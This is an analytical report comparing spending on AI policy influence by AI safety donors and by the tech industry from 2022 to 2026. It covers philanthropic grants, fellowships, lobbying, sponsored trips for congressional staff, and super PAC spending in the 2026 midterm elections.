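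At least eight groups that work wholly or partly on policy received grants in 2025: RAND, CNAS, GovAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Oxford's AI governance initiative, the advocacy group Global Shield, the Tarbell Center and Training for Good, whose money was for a policy fellowship. If they averaged $3 million each, roughly what GovAI got, the total was $24 million. If they averaged $5.5 million, the size of RAND's April 2023 grant, it was $44 million. A plausible range for 2025 is therefore $25 million to $45 million, or 6% to 11% of the foundation's AI giving. By the same reasoning, the total was perhaps $10 million to $30 million in each of the previous three years, though there is less evidence for those years.

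Grants that Coefficient Giving arranges for other donors could raise these figures. It directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, about a fifth of its total. Some of that money does not appear on its public lists or in Good Ventures' tax returns.

### Other safety donors

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the roughly $550 million that the bulletin estimates for all the funders it lists in 2025. The estimates are best guesses from public information and cover AI safety as a whole, and the total includes some double counting. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors on where to give, was second and directed about $60 million, more than twice as much as in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made 89 grants worth about $35 million.

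Nobody has split those two sums between policy and research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund probably has the strongest political purpose of the large donors, because its funder, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, lists the restrictions on AI he would like to see, including speed limits, certificates for data centres, liability laws and off-switches. Tallinn is a better example than Moskovitz for critics looking for a donor with a detailed legislative programme, though his fund is less than a tenth the size of Moskovitz's.

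The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, makes grants and also employs its own policy staff in Washington and Brussels. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. The size of that gift is a poor guide to the institute's yearly spending on policy.

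The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, was briefly another very large donor in 2022. It opened in February and reported about $132 million in grants and investments by the end of June, across pandemic preparedness, AI and other causes. The exchange collapsed in November and its bankruptcy estate tried to recover some of the grants, so recipients kept less than the fund had promised. Any yearly series of safety donors' spending should therefore mark 2022 as unusual.

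The bulletin estimates that donors will give far more in 2026, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $350 million through Longview. The Coefficient Giving figure may be too high, since its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in March that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is third on the 2026 list with an expected $250 million. It gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. If it spends as expected, one of the largest sources of safety philanthropy will depend on the value of OpenAI.

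### The argument that advocates get too little

A common complaint within the AI safety movement is that its donors neglect politics. *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts more than $100 million of industry lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent. The $100 million covers the companies' lobbying on every subject. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might deceive their developers, received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) similarly argues that policy and advocacy are much more neglected than technical research.

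The evidence for the complaint is weaker than it first looks. The forum post counted 158 grants in Coefficient Giving's main AI fund in 2025 and found only three for policy work, to RAND, IAPS and Training for Good. A commenter then named five more recipients with grants above $1 million, including GovAI and CNAS, and the post's author conceded that searching for the word "policy" had been a poor method. The list was also headed "featured grants", so it may have been incomplete. Another commenter objected that some 501(c)(3) charities, such as PauseAI, campaign in public, so tax category does not reliably separate research from advocacy.

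The post's evidence on lobbying itself is stronger. Its author found only one large grant to a 501(c)(4) group in Coefficient Giving's database, $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024. There are ordinary legal reasons why such gifts are scarce. A private foundation that gives to a 501(c)(4) group must supervise how the group spends the money, under a procedure called expenditure responsibility, and most foundations avoid the trouble. Individual donors cannot deduct gifts to these groups from their taxable income. By the post's calculation, a $1 million gift to a charity costs someone with an income of $5 million only $658,750 after federal tax, so a gift to a lobbying group at the same personal cost would be much smaller.

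Coefficient Giving's staff have said that Good Ventures does not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, though the boundaries are fuzzy and staff recommend such projects to other donors. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote in January 2025 that the foundation had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, including the Foundation for American Innovation. Staff replied that millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but that years of searching had turned up few projects good enough to fund. Critics inside the movement said that would-be founders on the right could see the main donor's sympathies and did not bother to apply, but neither side offered numbers that would settle the disagreement.

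These limits complicate the capture charge. A donor who wanted to write legislation would be expected to pay for lobbyists, which Coefficient Giving mostly does not do. But think-tank research and fellowships can influence laws without anyone lobbying for a bill, and the foundation helps create the groups that do this work. Berger wrote that for many of its best grants, staff first had to recruit a founder or, in effect, start the organisation themselves. He also warned his colleagues against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

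### What companies pay think tanks and universities

No comparable table is possible for companies. Google, for example, names the think tanks and other outside groups that receive its largest policy contributions, but doesn't give the amounts. Large Washington think tanks usually list donors by broad ranges, such as $100,000 to $250,000, and rarely say which project a company's money paid for. Companies can also fund work through academic departments, trade associations or individual researchers' consultancies, which have different disclosure rules or none.

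Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) seeks money from federal research funds, foundations, individuals, corporate philanthropy and corporate research grants, according to its statement *Independence and Influence*. The institute says that no outsider sets its research agenda or decides its results, and it has published a fundraising policy. It also runs a yearly AI boot camp for congressional staff, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Company money may help pay for the boot camp, since it helps support the institute, but the institute's statement doesn't include the figures needed to work out how much.

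The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that large technology companies founded in 2016 to discuss good practice. Its main corporate contributions go to general operating costs and come without conditions, so that a company cannot buy influence over a particular programme (Partnership on AI, *Transparency and Governance*). This is a sensible protection, but it also means that nobody can trace a company's money to any one piece of policy work.

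Sums become public mainly when a company wants to announce them. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, said it would give $7.5 million over five years to an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich. This is still one of the few European figures of this kind. Companies have no reason to announce gifts that would embarrass them, so a total built from press releases would be incomplete and biased.

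Meta supported the American Edge Project from its launch. The group has run advertisements arguing that strict rules on American technology companies would help China. More recently it has said the same about rules on open-source AI, which Meta was then promoting with its own models. As a 501(c)(4), the group does not have to name its donors. Its tax returns show how much it raised each year, but usually not how much of that came from Meta. Not all of its spending is about AI.

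Public records are not enough to establish how much industry gives in total to think tanks, universities and advocacy groups. The total could be several times what safety donors give, or it could be less. Defenders of safety donors who argue that industry spends far more have good figures for lobbying but none for this kind of funding, which is what critics first complained about.

### Trips for congressional staff

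Travel is better documented, because congressional staff must file a disclosure when a private group pays for a trip. In *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips*, Moore (2026) used these filings to track the Innovative Future Collective, a nonprofit that a political fundraising firm set up in December 2024. Over about a year, the collective took senior House and Senate aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London, where they visited companies including Meta, Amazon and the defence contractors Palantir and Anduril. In London they stayed at a five-star hotel. Twelve of the collective's 15 advisers were current or recent corporate lobbyists, and at least six of those lobbied for AI companies or investors such as OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. The collective says it brings together industry, government and experts so that lawmakers can see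 what AI does.

A second nonprofit, the ITI Institute, belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. In May 2026 it flew a dozen aides to Austin for three days of company tours and meetings with executives from firms such as Google, Nvidia and Dell. The guests included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to the majority whip, and the legislative directors of two Democrats who co-chair their party's AI task force (Shaw 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*).

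Four days after the aides came home, two House members published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would stop states from making new AI rules for three years and require large developers to undergo safety audits twice a year. The trade association praised its preemption of state laws. The draft must have been mostly complete before the aides left, so the trip can hardly have produced it. Any influence the trip had would have been on the later negotiations, when the same aides would advise their bosses on what to change.

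The trips cost little. If each guest cost $3,000, the Austin trip cost $36,000, less than half of what the Center for AI Policy spent on lobbying in one quarter of 2025. But a trip gives its sponsor several days of a busy aide's attention, so the dollar cost probably understates its worth. Think tanks arrange trips as well as trade groups. The Foundation for American Innovation, one of the think tanks Todd said Open Philanthropy had dropped, co-sponsors a network that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. The foundation also trains mid-career conservative staff.

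### Horizon's fellows and the AAAS fellows

Congress depends on outside expertise partly because it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s. The office wrote about 750 reports for congressional committees over 23 years and cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money, according to Transformer. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now cost nearer $100 million. A unit of the Government Accountability Office has taken over some of the work, but companies, lobbyists and privately funded fellows do much of the rest.

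The two most comparable programmes are Horizon's fellowship and a 2023 AI cohort from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The AAAS, which publishes the journal *Science*, has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973. Its 2023 cohort placed six fellows in congressional offices, with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia.

| | Horizon | AAAS cohort on AI |
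|---|---|---|
| Money | Mainly foundations and donor-advised funds | Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia |
| Selection of fellows | Horizon | AAAS |
| Choice of office | Fellows apply to hosts, who make offers | Fellows and offices choose each other |
| Where they work | Congress, federal agencies, White House, think tanks | Congress |
| Length | One to two years | One year |
| Subjects | AI, biotechnology and other new technology | AI |

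Horizon selects its fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid test. Fellows then choose which offices to approach, Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews, and most get several offers. The host office directs all of a fellow's work, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, an advertisement for the programme, lists past hosts including the Defense and Commerce Departments, the White House and Senate committees, and mentions ten weeks of part-time training. On paper, neither Horizon nor its funders can tell a fellow what to do, but they can influence policy earlier, by choosing whom to accept and what to teach. Fellows who arrive convinced that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe would not need instructions to act on that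 view. Horizon's conflict-of-interest policies cover the selection of applicants, according to Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofits' tax filings, but readers have to request the documents.

AAAS fellowships normally require a doctorate, or a master's degree in engineering plus several years' experience. The five companies did not pick the fellows. AAAS was an intermediary between them and Congress, much as Horizon is for Open Philanthropy, but the funders' interests differed. Each of the five companies sells AI products or the hardware they run on, and would be subject to the rules that the fellows' employers were discussing. Open Philanthropy had a view about what the rules should be, and had the ties to OpenAI and Anthropic that Politico described.

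The AAAS cohort cost less than Horizon's programme. Opportunity Desk lists Horizon's pay for its next cohort as $130,000 per fellow, plus $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for training and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. At those rates, the six AAAS fellows would cost at most $918,000 a year. Horizon spent $5.2 million in total in 2024, up from $4.2 million in 2023 and $222,005 in 2022, according to Grantable, a service that compiles tax filings. Horizon also had more fellows, as Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows in 2023, though they were spread across agencies and think tanks.

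The AAAS cohort's five funders are named, but the amount each paid is not public. Horizon's grant amounts are public, but many of its donors are unnamed. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of that in 2023. About $17.7 million, or 59%, came from organisations that mostly pass on other people's money, such as the National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million, with its purpose given as "health") and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($6.5 million).

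In 2024, no grant to Horizon was made in the name of Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy. The $10.9 million that came through the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable may have come from Moskovitz and Tuna, from donors whom Open Philanthropy advised, or from someone else. Politico reported an initial grant of nearly $3 million in 2022, but the filings for that year show only $100,000 under an Open Philanthropy name. The rest may have come through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, or Good Ventures may have paid it in 2023, in which case the yearly table above counts it twice.

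Horizon spent $9.7 million over the three years, about a third of the grants it received, and held $20 million in assets at the end of 2024. Counting grants therefore overstates the fellowship activity that safety donors paid for in a given year, while counting Horizon's expenses leaves out money that will pay for fellows later.

The two programmes are also partly linked. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $150,000 to AAAS and $240,000 to TechCongress, which Horizon's defenders had named in 2023 as examples of other organisations that pay for fellows in Congress.

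## Who spent more on the 2026 US elections?

Charities such as Horizon are not allowed to campaign in elections, so the money for election advertising about AI policy comes mostly from the founders, executives and staff of AI companies and from their investors. In the 2026 midterm elections, these donors funded two rival networks of super PACs. Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, raised far more than its rival from publicly named donors. But the two sides spent similar amounts on advertising for and against candidates for Congress, and the side that wants stronger safeguards probably spent slightly more. Industry has a clear lead only if Meta's committees, which work on state elections, are included.

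### Leading the Future and its donors

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with a promise of $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that it would help friendly Democrats and Republicans and oppose politicians it saw as holding the AI industry back. Its main aim is a single federal framework that would override stricter state rules. The lead super PAC buys no advertising for candidates itself but passes money to Think Big, which works on Democratic races, and American Mission, which works on Republican ones. In October 2026 the network added Building the Future, for candidates who support data centres. The founders copied this design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two groups share a strategist.

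Four people gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that the Leading the Future network had raised by late November 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's tracker of federal filings. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and the same again in February 2026. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. The next-largest named individual donor, the investor Ron Conway, gave $500,000.

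Relying on so few donors is risky. Brockman planned to give another $25 million but backed out after OpenAI employees objected to the network's campaign against Alex Bores, a New York candidate, according to a Bloomberg story in NDTV Profit. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* dates his decision to September 2026. In mid-October Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it and said through a spokesman that he would not give again.

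### Public First and its donors

Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Its central group is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) run by two former House members, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. It works through three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC.

Most of the super PACs' money comes from the nonprofit Public First Action. In an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) found that the nonprofit had given them $24.3 million: $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC. Its donors are mostly unnamed.

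Public First PAC also raises money directly from named donors. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million and that five Anthropic employees together gave $2.2 million. A software engineer at Google DeepMind gave $250,000. Of the $4.4 million Public First PAC had paid out by the time of Koltai's article, it passed $4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values.

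Most of these donors build AI, whereas the critics of 2023 were worried about a foundation. Public First Action has not named all its funders, so outsiders cannot tell whether the unnamed ones include individual safety donors.

### Anthropic's $40 million

Journalists often call Public First's super PACs "Anthropic-backed", which is only loosely true. On 12 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action to educate the public about AI and promote safeguards. The announcement contained no restriction on election spending, and that day Bloomberg Government ran a story headlined *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

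On 21 July Anthropic announced a second gift of $20 million, bringing the total to $40 million. This time it added that neither gift could be used "to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state, or local office". Transformer had already reported a bar on federal elections in an article that mentioned only the first gift, so the condition probably predates the second. But Anthropic's February announcement leaves unclear whether the condition applied from the start.

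Public First Action could easily have respected the condition. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, the group claimed before the second gift to have raised more than $80 million, and only $20 million of that came from Anthropic. The other $60 million would have covered the $24.3 million in transfers to super PACs more than twice over.

Still, the condition makes less difference than it seems to, because a large gift for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns. It also gives the group more legal room to campaign, since a 501(c)(4) may not make elections its main activity and a bigger education budget makes election spending a smaller share of the total. A critic can fairly say that Anthropic strengthened the group's electoral work, but not that it paid for the advertisements.

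The condition also does not cover Amodei's personal $1 million. He gave it in May to the super PAC, which can spend it for or against any candidate (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026).

### Meta's committees and the Guardrails Alliance

Meta funds its own committees and is not among Leading the Future's named donors. Its committees concentrate on the states, where most AI laws are being written. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* reports that the company put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, which fights state AI bills. Another $65 million was for Forge the Future, which supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which supports Democrats. Meta has also pledged tens of millions to its California committee.

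If the $45 million and the $65 million do not overlap, Meta committed $110 million, more than Leading the Future has raised. They may overlap, since Axios took the larger figure from the New York Times and the smaller one from its own earlier reporting. Both figures are what Meta set aside, and much less is known about what the committees spent. The Texas Tribune found that one committee spent more than $1.2 million on Texas primaries, including races for comptroller and the state legislature. Committees like these report to state authorities, so the federal totals below exclude their spending.

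The Guardrails Alliance is much smaller. Democratic organisers founded it in June 2026 with money from technology workers, and it campaigns for safety rules and workers' rights and against AI billionaires' influence on elections. It had nearly $400,000 at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Two OpenAI employees had given it $205,000, which put them on the opposite side from their company's president. It later spent more than $1 million against two candidates, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez and the Montana Republican Aaron Flint, and both lost. Two summaries of the same TechCrunch report differ on whether it spent that much in total or against each candidate.

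### Why the totals differ

The same dollar can appear several times in these networks' accounts. If a donor gives Leading the Future $10 million, the super PAC reports it as money raised, then as money paid out when it transfers the sum to Think Big. Think Big reports it as money received, then as an independent expenditure when it buys advertisements. Adding up both groups' payments therefore counts $10 million of spending as $20 million.

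By 14 October, Leading the Future had taken in $75.98 million and paid out $52.16 million, but $47 million of the payments were contributions to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. The network's super PACs had spent $37.3 million on advertising and other independent expenditures, according to Citation Needed's November count. Adding that to the lead committee's payments counts transferred money twice and gives $89.5 million, more than the network ever raised.

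The groups themselves announce higher totals. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million, but federal filings account for $80.8 million. The difference may include money for its advocacy arm, Build American AI, and pledges that donors did not fulfill, such as Brockman's second $25 million. In July the two networks together claimed more than $200 million, but they had spent only about $44 million on candidates by the end of June, according to a CNBC analysis that Rep. Lieu's office republished.

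Independent expenditures are the best basis for comparison because each is the final purchase, and the buyer must report which candidate it supported or opposed. The table compares counts of this spending with the totals Bloomberg published after the election. CNBC's count comes from UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, and the July count comes from Citation Needed's *Networks*. The November figure for the safeguards side is the tracker's $79 million total for all AI super PACs, reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), minus Leading the Future's $37.3 million.

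| Millions of dollars | For stronger safeguards | For lighter regulation | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation Needed, July | 20.8 | 24.7 | The two networks, federal races |
| CNBC, to 20 October | 39.0 | about 34 | Groups on each side, federal races |
| Citation Needed, November | about 42 | 37.3 | AI super PACs, federal races |
| Bloomberg, November | more than 63 | at least 54 | Public First's own number; basis unclear for Leading the Future |

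The safeguards side moved ahead between July and October, but part of the change comes from counting more groups. The two networks alone spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to The Intercept's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Leading the Future spent $27.4 million of that, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which leaves about $23 million for Public First. CNBC reports $32.1 million in primary spending on the safeguards side, which probably includes about $9 million from other groups. Public First may therefore have spent a little less than Leading the Future, even though its side as a whole spent a little more.

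None of these leads is large enough to rely on. CNBC's four subtotals, for primaries and general elections on each side, add up to $73 million, but the total in the UA.News summary is $78.5 million. Curi's mid-October count of $48 million for the safety side is higher than any count from filings, perhaps because it included individuals' gifts to campaigns.

Bloomberg's totals are harder to explain. Public First supplied its own figure of $63 million, which might include state races, staff, or advertisements that its nonprofit bought. The nonprofit does not have to publish its spending. The $54 million for Leading the Future is close to the $52 million that the lead committee had paid out by mid-October, so Bloomberg may have counted money leaving that committee, some of which its affiliates had not yet spent. The $54 million might also include state races, since the network spent more than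 $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida.

All of these counts were made before early December, when the super PACs' reports on the weeks around the election were due. Those reports could raise the totals for donations and running costs. The total for independent expenditures should change less, because super PACs have to report large expenditures within a day or two during a campaign.

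### New York's 12th district

The networks spent more on one Democratic primary in Manhattan than on any other race. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on the safety of advanced AI. By 19 February 2026, Leading the Future's network had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm was starting to spend $450,000 in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

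Think Big had spent about $8 million against Bores by the vote in June. CNBC and Bloomberg both report that Jobs and Democracy spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, which implies closer to $13 million for Bores, the figure Mission Local also gives. The Guardrails Alliance spent nearly $300,000 to help him, and one Anthropic researcher gave $790,000 to Dream NYC, another committee that supported him. Forty-five Anthropic employees gave $254,000 directly to his campaign, and 16 OpenAI employees gave $86,000.

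Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%. Politico's post-election report *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes him as "buried by Big Tech's coffers", which is misleading because his supporters outspent his attackers by between 3:2 and 2:1. The attacks may have hurt him more per dollar, or come early enough to fix voters' opinion of him. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who cared about the issue did not have to choose Bores. One critic of Leading the Future told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that the network did not celebrate because it knew it was not responsible for the result. Its silence is weak evidence either way, since a group trying to look less like a bully would also have kept quiet.

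Leading the Future put more than a fifth of its candidate spending into the race, and the safeguards side put in over a third of its own. CNBC's count has the safeguards side ahead overall, but without this race, which that side lost, the industry's supporters would lead by about $26 million to $24 million.

Leading the Future's victory may have hurt it more than it helped. Brockman withdrew his money afterward, and safety advocates began to give more to the other side. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

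### What the November results can and cannot show

In November, 10 of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First supported won (59%), as did at least 41 of the 48 whom Leading the Future supported (85%). News organisations had not yet called two of Leading the Future's other races when Bloomberg published these figures. These success rates do not show that Leading the Future's money worked better.

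Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, which their party would have won anyway. A donor who backed only safe-seat candidates would have a success rate close to 100% without influencing any outcome. Fairshake's record shows how much this matters. A spokesman claimed that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that they had won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half of Fairshake's money had backed losers.

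Leading the Future's record looks similar, though the sample of close races is small. It spent about $5 million on Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. American Mission backed Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina with more than $500,000 each, and both lost. Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat the network had helped in his primary, won a hard race in Florida against Republican Scott Singer, who had received nearly $857,000 in support from Public First's side.

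The two networks' success rates also partly reflect the national swing. Democrats gained at least 45 House seats and nine Senate seats, and most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races lost. Each network's rate therefore depends on how many Republicans it supported in competitive seats.

By CNBC's count, about three quarters of the money went to primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, when Leading the Future still had about $34 million in cash across its network.

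Spending on primaries in safe seats was sensible because the primary decides who goes to Congress. American Mission paid for nearly half of all advertising on behalf of Chris Gober, a Texas Republican who won the nomination for an open House seat. The money could well have made a difference there, but a win in November would be no evidence that it did. His primary win is only weak evidence, because the network may have picked someone who was going to win anyway. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Texas Tribune that the groups were spending on candidates who already agreed with them. Measuring the effect of the money would require comparing these candidates with similar ones who received none.

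The advertisements make it even harder to read the results as votes on AI policy. Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many never mentioned AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement calling Gober a "MAGA warrior" and another praising Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having fought MAGA. Public First's super PACs also changed their message about Trump to suit different voters.

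Some winners do not share their supporters' views. After the election McAdams called for federal guardrails on AI, and Donalds endorsed state AI regulation, which Leading the Future's funders oppose.

### Beside Fairshake and Elon Musk

Neither AI network was among the largest spenders of 2026. Fairshake spent $166 million, about twice the $79 million that Citation Needed counted for all the AI super PACs together. Spending on political advertising in the midterms had passed $11 billion by the end of October, so the AI super PACs' total equaled less than 1% of that.

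Elon Musk spent far more than either industry's super PACs. Bloomberg put his total at more than $445 million just after the election, and reports filed in December raised it to $486 million, according to the Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). Only two of the 40 candidates on whom he spent at least $100,000 won.

It would probably be wrong to count Musk's $486 million as AI industry money, although he owns an AI developer, xAI, through SpaceX. Most of it went to general Republican causes, and at least $215 million supported one Senate candidate in Texas. Including it would also make every other figure here look trivial. Smaller donations are hard to classify too. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in this election cycle, of which $50 million went to Leading the Future. The Brockmans gave Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., as much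 as they gave Leading the Future. Donors to a president's super PAC may want many things from him, and federal filings do not record whether AI policy is one of them.

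## How large is the gap when the figures are put side by side?

Industry and safety groups spent nearly the same amount on candidate advertising in 2026, but companies spent far more on lobbying. For grants, only the safety donors have usable totals. An overall ratio depends on which spending is counted. For 2025, it can range from a few cents to eighteen dollars of industry spending for every safety dollar.

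The table combines the three channels. A dash means that no usable figure exists, which is not the same as zero.

| Millions of dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying on all subjects, largest technology companies | 69 | – | – | 109 | – |
| Lobbying, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | near 0 | 1.1 | at most 3.8 | 11.1 | about 14 (to September) |
| Lobbying, safety groups | – | – | – | about 3 | – |
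| Company grants to think tanks, fellowships and universities | – | – | – | – | – |
| Coefficient Giving's policy grants, listed | 5.1 to 8.1 | 8.5 to 20.3 | 6.5 | 5.4 to 9.8 | – |
| Coefficient Giving's policy grants, estimated | 10 to 30 | 10 to 30 | 10 to 30 | 25 to 45 | – |
| Election spending for lighter regulation | – | – | – | – | 37 |
| Election spending for stronger safeguards | – | – | – | – | about 42 |

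The $69 million covers five companies and the $109 million covers more, so the first row can't be read as a trend. In the second row, the 2023 figure combines the $260,000 that *AI Lobby Expands* gives for OpenAI with Anthropic's $210,000 and Nvidia's roughly $600,000. The 2025 figure combines $3 million for OpenAI, $3.1 million for Anthropic and $5 million for Nvidia. For 2026, the known reports total $12.8 million but don't include Nvidia's first quarter. Axios reported that Nvidia kept its spending steady, so the table uses its 2025 quarterly average, about $1.25 million, for that quarter.

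The $3 million figure for safety groups assumes ten groups at $300,000 each. In the row for listed grants, the lower number includes only grants for policy alone, and the higher one adds grants that also paid for other work. The election rows use the November count of federal independent expenditures.

### What cannot be added

The table leaves out Bloomberg Government's figure of $130 million in AI-related income for lobbying firms, because the clients' own totals already include much of it. Hillier's *Feeling the Elephant* examines a report of one such payment, $60,000 from Microsoft to the Washington firm West Front Strategies in the last quarter of 2024.

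The table also leaves out transfers between political committees, but counting only spending by Public First's own committees would miss the advertisements paid for by its gifts to other committees. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tracker of campaign filings, records that Public First Action also gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC that spent $621,000 against one of Wiener's rivals.

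Even filed figures can change. According to the tracker, Public First's Democratic super PAC reported spending $1 million against a candidate in Illinois, then amended every line to zero.

Grants can also be counted twice. Horizon's grants to AAAS and TechCongress, which total $390,000, came from money that donors had already given Horizon. The table has no row for Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action because the nonprofit has not published how it spent the money, and any lobbying it paid for belongs in the lobbying rows.

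### How much company lobbying concerns AI

If a tenth of the technology companies' $109 million for 2025 concerned AI, they spent $10.9 million on it. A quarter would be $27 million, and half would be $54.5 million. These amounts are roughly 4, 9 and 18 times the safety groups' $3 million.

The 10% share is almost certainly too low. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent $11.1 million between them, nearly all of it on AI in some sense. If the $109 million includes them, as seems likely, a 10% share would mean that Google, Meta, Microsoft and the others spent nothing on AI. A 25% share would mean those other companies spent about $16 million of their $98 million on AI, or 16%, and a 50% share would mean they spent 44%.

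The lobbying reports give only a hint about which is closer. The line Hillier quotes from Microsoft's report lists seven subjects, including AI, cloud computing, privacy and government surveillance. In early 2026 Axios also listed seven for Microsoft; one was AI in education, and the others included tax, digital trade and software patents. If companies divided their money evenly among seven subjects, AI would get 14% of the $98 million, or $14 million. Adding the three AI companies' spending brings the total to about $25 million.

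This makes 25% the most reasonable of the three shares, but the support for it is weak, since companies are unlikely to divide their lobbying evenly among subjects. Some of the other subjects, such as copyright and children's online safety, now partly concern AI.

### Which grants count as policy work

The safety donors' figures have a similar problem. Open Philanthropy filed GovAI's general support, the Safe AI Forum's policy work and a $358,850 grant to the Forecasting Research Institute under one heading, the potential risks of advanced AI. The Forecasting Research Institute grant paid for forecasts about "tripwire" evaluations, which test whether a model has reached a dangerous capability. That is research, but the people who write safety rules are among its most likely users.

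The narrowest count of safety-philanthropy spending on policy influence includes only advocacy. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, an essay series on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the field has three governance researchers for every advocate. If funding were split in the same proportion, about a quarter of Coefficient Giving's estimated policy grants for 2025, or $6 million to $11 million, would have gone to advocacy. The broadest count includes everything except technical research, up to $243 million, although much of that went to general training.

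The next table shows how many dollars the technology companies spent on AI lobbying in 2025 for each dollar the safety side spent. A number below 1 means the safety side spent more.

| What counts as safety spending | Safety total ($ millions) | 10% of company lobbying | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety groups' lobbying only | 3 | 3.6 | 9.1 | 18 |
| The same, with Anthropic's lobbying moved to the safety side | 6.1 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 8.4 |
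| Lobbying and listed policy-only grants | 8.4 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Lobbying and the lower grant estimate | 28 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Lobbying and the higher grant estimate | 48 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Lobbying and all non-technical giving | 246 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

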